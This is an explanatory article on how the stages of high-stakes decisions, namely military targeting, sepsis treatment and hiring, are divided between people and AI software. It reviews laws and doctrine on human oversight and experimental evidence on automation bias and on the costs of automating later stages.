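# Which stages of a high-stakes decision should stay human when AI assists

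## What are the stages of an AI-assisted decision?

In an AI-assisted decision, software does part of the work and people do the rest. Armies use such software to pick out vehicles in drone footage, hospitals use it to flag patients who may be getting worse, and employers use it to sort job applications. Much of it consists of decision-support systems, which provide information or recommendations while a person formally decides. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can kill someone, damage their health or take away their livelihood.

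A high-stakes decision has distinct stages, and a machine can take over one while people keep the next. Someone chooses what the system should look for, someone or something collects the data, a candidate is identified, somebody checks it or fails to, and then a drug is given or a missile is fired. Debates about these systems often focus on whether "a human" makes the decision, but that question is too coarse to answer when the stages can be divided between people and machines. Armed forces have documented their stages in great detail, so their scheme is a convenient, though limited, template for other fields.

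### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military sequence find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). It runs from detecting a possible target to judging what the strike did. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, explains that the word "chain" fits because an interruption at any stage can break the whole attack. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual for all the American services, sets out each stage's inputs and outputs.

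Suppose an army is hunting a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has been firing on a town. In the *find* stage, a drone films a farm road, and recognition software marks a long vehicle under some trees. So far the army has only an "emerging target", a detection that deserves a closer look. Staff may treat it as a potential target, pass it to a slower planning process, keep watching, or drop it. If it turns out to be an ambulance, they can put it on the no-strike list.

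In *fix*, analysts turn more sensors on the vehicle to establish what it is and exactly where. This stage should produce a positive identification (one based on observed characteristics such as shape or radio emissions), a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike will last. Here a second drone shows launch tubes, and the analysts guess that the crew will drive off within twenty minutes.

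In the *track* stage, the drone follows the launcher as it drives off. If the launcher disappears into a barn and a similar truck comes out, the analysts have lost the track and must go back to the fix stage, or perhaps even the find stage. Tracking continues until the army knows what effect the attack had.

The decision is made in the stage called *target*. Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders that limit when and how troops may use force) and the lists of restricted targets. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby and work out several ways to attack. Because a farmhouse is close to the road, they rule out artillery and recommend firing a small guided missile once the truck reaches open ground. An authorised officer approves. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*,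 this can be the longest stage because it has so many requirements.

In *engage*, the crew must receive and understand the order. They then confirm that the vehicle is hostile and fire. *Assess* begins with staff making a first estimate of the damage from the drone's pictures of the wreck. After a confirmed miss, the commander may authorise another shot.

In real operations, the stages overlap and repeat, and an armed drone with good sensors can perform all six by itself. The divisions are also partly a matter of convention. NATO (2016) inserts an "exploit" stage before assess, while the US Army uses a different sequence: decide, detect, deliver, assess.

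AI's main use in the kill chain is to save time. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, arranging a fire mission by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or more after an observer saw the target. The ministry describes software that speeds up every stage without replacing any: image recognition to find and fix targets, video analysis to track them, and ranking algorithms to help staff choose a weapon.

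### The goal comes first

By the time the drone reaches the farm road, somebody has already decided that rocket launchers matter more than, say, supply trucks. The kill chain contains no stage for that choice. It sits inside a larger process, the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases:

1. commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent
2. target development and prioritisation
3. capabilities analysis, which matches weapons and other means to targets
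4. commander's decision and force assignment
5. mission planning and force execution
6. combat assessment

The kill chain (F2T2EA) belongs to the fifth phase of the targeting cycle. The Joint Targeting School still teaches it to American forces as a process within the cycle. Its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) has a one-hour lesson on F2T2EA and a three-hour exercise on the first phase, in which students write targeting guidance to meet a commander's objectives.

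The Joint Chiefs of Staff call understanding the commander's guidance and intent the first and most important activity in targeting, because these "set the course for all that follows". The guidance sets priorities, the criteria for identifying a target and the actions that troops may take against it. It should also convey how much risk the commander will tolerate. A commander may accept more danger to civilians and friendly troops to destroy a chemical weapon quickly in a major war, but the same danger in a limited operation may call for slower and more careful coordination. Setting this guidance is goal selection, which includes deciding both what the decision is meant to achieve and which errors are acceptable.

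Staff also draw up the measures of success at this early point, so the goal affects the last stage as well as the first. Destroying a launcher counts as success if the measure is launchers destroyed, but if the measure is an end to the shelling of the town, the strike hasn't succeeded until the rockets stop. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff absorbed in daily operations can lose sight of the objectives, and that execution then declines into "blind target servicing".

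A person can therefore supervise all six links of the chain without having helped choose the goal. A commander can also set the priorities and let software handle much of what comes after.

### Checking has no stage of its own

Verification means checking, before acting, that the facts and the recommendation are correct. None of the six stages in the chain is called verification. When Johnson and colleagues broke the stages down into 28 functions, the checks fell under three of them: "validate detection" under fix, "validate target / threat" under track, and "verify rules of engagement" under target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also spread the checks across stages. They place positive identification in fix, and validation and the estimate of civilian harm in target. A further identity check comes before the shot and continues during the attack. Italy entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine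 to say that positive identification also belongs in fix for targets that come up at short notice.

People check something different at each stage. Analysts at the fix stage ask whether the vehicle is a launcher, and those tracking it ask whether it is still the same vehicle. Those at the target stage ask whether the army may attack it and whether doing so serves the objective. Just before firing, the crew check whether anything has changed, such as a school bus pulling up behind it. Someone can answer one of these questions correctly without knowing the answers to the others. For example, a lawyer who reviews the strike on the launcher will normally take the identification as given.

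Approval is a separate step in which an authorised person formally allows a decision to go ahead. It comes at the end of the target stage, and the officer who gives it may have done none of the checking. A rule that a person must approve every strike therefore does not specify who established that the truck was a launcher, or whether software did.

Some of the checking happens before the kill chain starts. Staff plan some targets in advance, while others, like the launcher, turn up during operations. Staff vet the planned targets in the second phase of the cycle, and when one later goes through the kill chain, the stages confirm decisions already made. An error from the second phase can therefore pass through every stage undetected. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 probably resulted from a failure in that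 phase.

### A model for decisions outside war

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the civilian researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four classes of function that a machine might perform. Information acquisition gathers data, and information analysis turns the data into an estimate or a prediction. Decision selection picks an action, and action implementation carries it out.

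The model's main contribution is to treat the level of automation as a separate choice for each class, from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital ward might collect vital signs automatically, have software compute a risk score, leave the choice of drug to a doctor and have a nurse give the injection. Later researchers use "degree of automation" for a combined measure, which rises when a machine covers more classes and when it does more of the work in each. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers judge a design first by its effect on human performance, since automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. Experimenters have since tested directly whether it matters which class a machine takes over.

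The table shows both schemes alongside two civilian cases: a patient with suspected sepsis and a job vacancy. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

| Kill chain | Four-stage model | Suspected sepsis | Job vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the chain:* commander's objectives | No equivalent | The hospital decides how many false alarms it will accept to catch a case early | The employer defines the job and decides which qualities count |
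| Find | Information acquisition | Monitors and blood tests supply data; an alert flags the patient | Advertisements and search software bring in applicants |
| Fix | Acquisition and analysis | A doctor examines the patient and looks for a source of infection | Software or a recruiter reads each CV against the criteria |
| Track | Acquisition and analysis, repeated | Nurses repeat the measurements as the patient's condition changes | The recruiter follows who is still available |
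| Target | Decision selection, with more analysis | The doctor weighs antibiotics, fluids and further tests, then chooses | A panel interviews a shortlist and chooses |
| Engage | Action implementation | A nurse gives the antibiotic | The employer sends an offer and the rejections |
| Assess | Acquisition and analysis of the results | Staff check blood pressure and laboratory results, then continue, change or stop treatment | A manager reviews how the new employee performs |

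The top row is empty in the four-stage model and lies outside the kill chain because both schemes take the goal as given. Option generation, which means producing the candidates or courses of action that someone will choose from, appears twice in the kill chain. The find and fix stages determine which vehicles, patients or applicants are considered, and the target stage produces the possible ways of dealing with them. An interview panel, however careful, never sees an applicant whom the software dropped while screening CVs.

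### Where the template fits badly

A patient usually takes part in the decision by describing symptoms, asking questions, and accepting or refusing what the doctor proposes, whereas a rocket crew hides from the people deciding about it. The patient's wishes also affect the goal. Someone near the end of a long illness may prefer comfort to intensive care, and the doctor may learn this only when treatment options are already under discussion. Goal selection then reopens in the middle of the sequence. In the military version, commanders can also revise their guidance partway through, but the target is not expected to prompt the change.

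The order of the stages also differs. Doctors who suspect sepsis often start antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the microbe, because waiting is dangerous, and the patient's response then becomes evidence about the diagnosis. In kill-chain terms, they engage before they have finished fixing, which for an army would mean firing at an unidentified target.

Hiring differs from the template in another way, because the applicants compete. A recruiter can verify every line of one CV and still not know whether to make an offer, because that depends on the other CVs. The outcome is also less final. A rejected candidate can reapply, correct a mistake or try another employer (who may use the same screening software), and a successful one can turn the job down. When a decision is reversible, some checking can wait until after execution. Assessment is weaker, though, because the employer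 sees how the new employee turned out but learns almost nothing about the people it rejected.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person keeps. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits until a person acts. With a human *on the loop*, it goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, it goes ahead and nobody can intervene in time. For example, software might draft rejection letters and hold them until a recruiter presses "send", send each one at midnight unless the recruiter withdraws it, or send them all as soon as it has scored the applications.

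Being on the loop is itself a job. Bainbridge (1983) identified two tasks that automation leaves to the operators of industrial processes: monitoring whether the system works correctly and, if it does not, calling in someone more experienced or taking over. Taking over requires the skill to run the process by hand, the knowledge to diagnose the fault, and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the system at that moment.

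Writers do not use the labels consistently. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine uses "human-in-the-loop" when a person takes the final decision to engage. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, uses "human-on-the-loop" for commanders who remain the final arbiters of lethal force, which sounds like much the same arrangement. It is safer to ask what the person can do at each stage, because one system can have a person in the loop at the engage stage and nobody at the find stage.

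The phrases describe a person's power to act, not how well the person uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. A doctor makes the first kind of error by prescribing antibiotics because of a false alert, and the second by overlooking a deteriorating patient because no alert sounded. Requiring a person to approve each recommendation does not prevent the second kind, because there is no recommendation to approve. Ukraine's recognition software, Avengers, identifies 70% of enemy equipment by the ministry's figures, so an officer who approves every strike will learn of the other 30% only if somebody else notices it.

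## At which stage do laws and military doctrine require a person?

If a rule required only "human involvement", an officer might satisfy it by signing an order, a doctor by being able to look up why software recommended a drug, and a loan officer by forwarding a credit score. These people take part at different stages of a decision and do very different amounts of work. The main rules in war, credit, hiring and medicine are more specific, though some require less than they seem to.

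### The duty to verify a target

The strictest and oldest duty to check comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It obliges the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack to check, as far as is feasible, that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and they must not launch the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. In the kill chain, these duties fall in the fix, target and engage stages.

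The words "plan or decide" cover more than just the officer who approves a strike. Staff who put a building on a target list weeks beforehand have the same duty, and the error behind the Minab school strike probably arose at that earlier stage.

Article 57 doesn't mention humans, since its drafters had no reason to. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes the common view that such rules bind persons, not weapons. Those persons may still use software to establish the facts. An analyst who relies on image recognition that outperforms the human eye may well be complying with Article 57, but may not be if they accept the software's label when a second drone was available to take another look.

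The word "feasible" weakens this requirement. States generally take it to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a short deadline lowers what the law requires. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94, and a legal officer who has thirty seconds to advise. According to the article, the law of war applies in full, but published Australian doctrine contains nothing on how to apply it to the software's recommendation. Its proposals include a short script for the legal officer, which begins with the question of whether the target is lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI".

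The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow the people in charge to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

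That phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a stretch of coast for an hour and destroy any air-defence radar it detects. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the time limit, and the drone then finds, fixes, tracks and attacks with nobody watching. This can comply with the directive if the drone stays within those limits and, when it can't, breaks off or asks the operator for more input. The human judgment comes before the kill chain starts, close to goal selection. The directive's text does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official claims in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive one "has always been in the loop".

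The directive has firmer requirements for approving the weapon itself. Three senior officials must agree before formal development begins, and three before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet had to go through this review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023). Sometimes the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends only on how the military intends to use a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous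 only because of policy.

A larger gap concerns software that proposes targets, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, people still apply the definition to the drone or missile and overlook the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets. One example of targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would still leave out a system that lists targets and waits for an officer to approve one, even if the system generated every option the officer sees.

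The policy is also unsettled. A January 2026 Pentagon memo on adopting AI "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), but the official who spoke to NOTUS months later treated the directive as still in force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December 2026 the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

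*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would put the phrase into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. Those records would at least let investigators reconstruct where the options came from. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon.

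### "Meaningful human control" and the Geneva talks

Outside the United States, the argument has mostly been about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It soon became the central demand of those who want a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to The Cove, 42 states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025. British policy also uses the phrase, alongside "appropriate human oversight", while NATO prefers "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

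"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, and its supporters place the person at different stages. On the strictest reading, a person must identify and approve each target shortly before the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 recommendations would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict. They would allow others without requiring a person to approve each target, but would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, and would keep a person able to intervene. People would exercise much of this control in advance, by setting the limits within which the weapon can select targets.

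*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for its effects. Having a person press a button doesn't guarantee either condition, and a system might meet both without that step.

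The American delegation made a related point against the phrase in Geneva in 2016. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the weapon recommended. This is a good objection to treating approval as proof of control, but it doesn't show that judgment exercised earlier is enough. A commander who set a patrol's limits an hour ago cannot know that a school bus has just stopped beside the radar. That matters less in open sea, where the facts may hardly change in an hour, than in a town, where they can change within seconds.

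States have discussed this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Pressure for a binding agreement was growing before the review conference in November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject in late October, and that a Peruvian diplomat had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed 98 governments in favor of one.

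Most states arrived in favour of a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal. On 21 November the parties agreed only to start working towards an international agreement on regulating these weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The stage at which a person must act is therefore still undecided. The working text that diplomats had reached by 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two rival terms without specifying what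 either requires.

### European rules on scores and high-risk systems

The best-known civilian rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the outcome.

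On its face, this rule is about approval. A bank could let software compute a score, have an employee click "refuse", and claim that a human had decided. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance they revised in 2018, under which a "token gesture" does not count as a human decision and the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also saw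 a gap in SCHUFA's reading, because the lender could not explain a score it hadn't computed, and the rule would not cover the agency, which could.

The ruling therefore extends Article 22 from approval back to the analysis that comes before it. The test is how much the later human decision actually depends on the machine's output, whatever the formal order of the stages. By the same reasoning, a company that ranks job applicants for an employer might itself be making decisions if recruiters reject nearly everyone below its cut-off. Courts still have to decide how strongly the human decision must depend on the output for Article 22 to apply.

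Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions don't require a person to approve every output, so a recruiter could supervise the software and intervene when needed.

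There is one exception, for systems that identify someone remotely from their face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though the law allows exemptions for policing, migration and border control.

Article 14 is not yet in force for the systems it covers. For uses such as hiring and credit, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover military systems.

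### Reviewing the basis of medical advice

American law treats medical software differently depending on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. Under a 2016 statute, some clinical decision-support software is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support or advise a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

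A program that recommends an antibiotic might pass the test by showing the patient data it used, the guideline it followed and any missing information. A sepsis alarm would not, in the FDA's view, because a doctor in an emergency doesn't have time to review it independently. Software that fails is still legal, but its manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator, which in effect does some of the checking that the clinician cannot.

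The condition concerns what the software lets a clinician do. Nobody has to show that doctors read the explanation, and a hospital where they never open it can still use the exempt product.

The FDA's guidance also used to affect option generation. In the 2022 version, software that gave one specific treatment or diagnosis generally fell under device regulation, while software that gave a list of options could avoid it. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In practice, though, the developer will often have decided that only one option is appropriate before the doctor sees the patient.

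### Who generates the options?

It would be neat to conclude that the law guards approval and ignores everything before it. The rules only partly fit that pattern.

| Rule | Where a person comes in | What the rule requires | Effect on option generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Verification, approval and execution | Planners and commanders check as far as feasible, and stop an attack that proves unlawful | Limits which targets and weapons they may choose; leaves open who proposes them |
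| Directive 3000.09 | Approval of the weapon; judgment over the use of force | Senior officials review many autonomous weapons; designers leave room for judgment | Usually leaves out software that only recommends targets |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Approval | Someone with real influence takes part, unless an exception applies | Since SCHUFA, producing a score can itself count as the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight and override during use | Competent people can understand, reverse or stop the system | Covers software that screens candidates, but lets it do the screening |
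| FDA guidance | Verification | A clinician can review the basis of the advice | Tolerates a single option in some cases |

Most of these rules place the person late in the sequence, at verification or approval, but they differ in how much work they require there. Article 57 and the two-person rule for biometric matches require people to verify. The FDA's condition and most of Article 14 only require developers to make checking possible, and a person who uses real authority at the end can satisfy Article 22.

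None of the five requires a person to generate the options. Some regulate the systems that do this. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires bias audits of screening tools. But even a conscientious overseer works mainly from the system's output and seldom sees the applicants or targets it left out. Article 57 comes closest to addressing this problem. When several targets would bring a similar military advantage, it requires attackers to select the one likely to endanger civilians least, but they can compare only the targets they know about.

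### Can people do what the rules expect?

Ben Green (2022) made a more basic objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand that human input be "meaningful". Green argued that all three approaches assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. The experimental evidence suggested that they mostly can't. People defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning do not reliably help.

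If that is right, an oversight rule can be harmful as well as ineffective. It reassures the public, which makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt, and it shifts blame from the agency that bought the system to the employee who was meant to catch its errors. Green would instead move the scrutiny earlier, requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before adoption.

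Other scholars accept much of the evidence but draw a narrower conclusion. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguished people who help make a decision from people who correct one a machine has made, because the two need different support. Laux would design institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible, much as democracies do with officials. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argued that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. On this view, an experiment in which oversight fails may show only that the participants lacked one of these.

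In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price questioned whether correcting errors is the only purpose of having a person oversee a system. A person may also be there to give reasons, slow a process down, treat the subject with dignity or bear moral responsibility. They argued that lawmakers should state which role they want filled and give the person the means to fill it. This answers part of Green's critique, since an official who is poor at spotting errors may still be good at hearing an appeal. It helps less with rules that rely on people to catch mistakes, such as Article 14 and the FDA's fourth condition. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but sets no measure of effectiveness. Green's proposal would require a public hospital to show, before buying a sepsis alarm, that its own doctors could tell false alerts from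 real ones.

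## Does it matter which stage is automated?

The rules on human oversight mostly put a person near the end of a decision and leave software free to do the earlier work. Whether this makes sense depends partly on how automation affects the people who remain. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested this by giving volunteers software aids that cover different stages of a task and then making the aids fail. An aid that covers more stages usually helps more while it works, but people cope worse when it fails. This effect seems to grow once the software chooses what to do as well as interpreting the data. Most of the volunteers were students, though, and researchers still disagree about whether trained professionals respond the same way.

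### Three aids in a simulated space capsule

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after the air supply of a simulated space capsule. The air supply ran automatically until something broke, such as an oxygen valve that stuck open. When an alarm came on, the student had to work out the cause, order the right repair, and control the faulty system by hand during the minute the repair took.

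Fourteen students did all of this unaided. The others, in groups of fourteen, had one of three aids:

- a *diagnosis aid*, which named the fault
- an *advice aid*, which also listed the actions to take
- a *full aid*, which named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student agreed

In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, these aids reach as far as information analysis, decision selection and action implementation respectively.

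Everyone worked through five blocks of 40 minutes, with no aid in the first block or the last. In the middle blocks, students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly, against 91% for the unaided group. Students with the full aid ordered the right repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for those with the other two aids, and the oxygen level was outside its target range for less time.

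In the last block, the students worked without the aids. Those who had used the diagnosis aid or the advice aid controlled the oxygen better than in the first block, presumably because they had been practising. Those who had used the full aid controlled it slightly worse than in the first block, although their diagnoses were no worse. The difference was fairly weak, but in the direction the researchers had expected.

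### Eighteen experiments together

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined this experiment with 17 others in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, counting automation of later stages as a higher degree. No experiment compared a system that did more at an early stage with one that did more at a late stage, a pair this method could not have ranked. They then ranked how well people performed with each system, treating two systems as tied if the original researchers had found no statistically significant difference.

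Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree, from +1 when they match exactly to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The three aids in the capsule experiment make three pairs. After the breakdown, students who had used the full aid did worse than each of the other two groups, which tied. The more automated aid therefore had the worse result in two pairs and the better result in none, which gives a tau of −0.82 after a correction for the tie. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the tau values across the experiments.

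| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average correlation | How the experiments split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no effect, 1 better |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no effect, 2 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

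The benefit in normal use is the most consistent result. The two drawbacks are less certain, and the one for situation awareness only just reached statistical significance. These correlations measure how consistently the results go in the same direction, not how large the effects are. An average of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%, and a breakdown that delayed people by two seconds could count as much as one that made them lose control of an aircraft.

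Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that each increase in automation brings some further risk, which implies that no middle setting is safe. Some earlier researchers had recommended a medium degree of automation to combine the benefits of high and low automation.

They did find that the risk seemed to jump when an aid went from only gathering or analysing information to also helping to select or carry out actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They favoured the explanation that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are given. An operator who has been choosing the actions knows roughly what state the system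 is in, while one who has been accepting them may have to find out during an emergency.

That −0.90 rests on very little evidence, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the capsule experiment, students with the advice aid coped as well as those with the diagnosis aid. The harm appeared only when the software also carried out the actions, one stage later than the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed. There is reasonable evidence that automating late stages does more harm than automating early ones, but not that the harm begins exactly between analysis and choice.

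### When the aid is wrong instead of absent

A complete breakdown is easy to notice because the aid stops, and the person then has to do the job without it. Current AI systems often fail by producing a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so the person has to notice the failure before any skill at the job can help. The −0.34 covers only complete breakdowns. Onnasch and colleagues counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and merged it with other measures, so their averages can't show how much the stage matters when the aid gives a wrong answer, but some of the individual experiments can.

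Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two decision aids with airline pilots in a flight simulator as ice built up on the simulated aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, call for nearly opposite responses, so confusing them can make things worse. One aid reported the kind of icing and left the response to the pilot, while the other also recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues, both aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

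Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task. They compared an aid that only supplied information with three that gave increasing help with the decision itself. All four improved performance when their advice was right. Wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than with no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single course of action.

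The space capsule experiment gave a different result. Near the end of the last aided block, all three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were imperfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, but 18 of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis: six with the diagnosis aid, seven with the advice aid and five with the full aid. Chance could easily explain those differences. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Lack of checking was only part of the problem, since 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

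The stage mattered for icing and for military command, but apparently not in the capsule. One possible reason is that the capsule's wrong diagnosis determined which repair to order, so once a student had accepted it, a list of further actions could do little extra harm. A pilot who had heard only that there was ice on the tail still had to choose a response, which gave another chance to notice that the aircraft felt wrong. If that is right, leaving the choice of action to a person protects against a mistaken analysis only when making the choice leads them to re-examine the evidence. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis can carefully choose the standard drug for it without noticing the error.

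Automating an early stage can also cause problems. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulation of air traffic control in which people had to spot aircraft on course to come too close to each other. One aid highlighted aircraft to check, and a more automated one handled a later stage of the task. Reliable highlighting could help people notice when the later-stage aid failed. But if the highlighting failed as well, they were worse at catching the error, apparently because they had relied on it to know where to look.

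*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), an experiment close to the kill chain, compared full automation with an arrangement in which a computer located and identified targets and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots who kept the final decision responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots who had handed over everything. The researchers took this as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. It is some support, but a pilot who monitors quickly may still fire at a target that the computer has misidentified.

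### Do professionals show the same effect?

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in industrial control rooms, think this undermines the whole finding. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked at the four experiments with other participants and saw little sign of a trade-off. They argued that complex workplaces differ in kind from laboratory tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

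The four experiments provide little evidence either way. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison includes another, the icing experiment, only as a case where more automation improved normal performance. But that experiment also provides the clearest evidence that wrong advice harms professionals' performance more when the software recommends an action.

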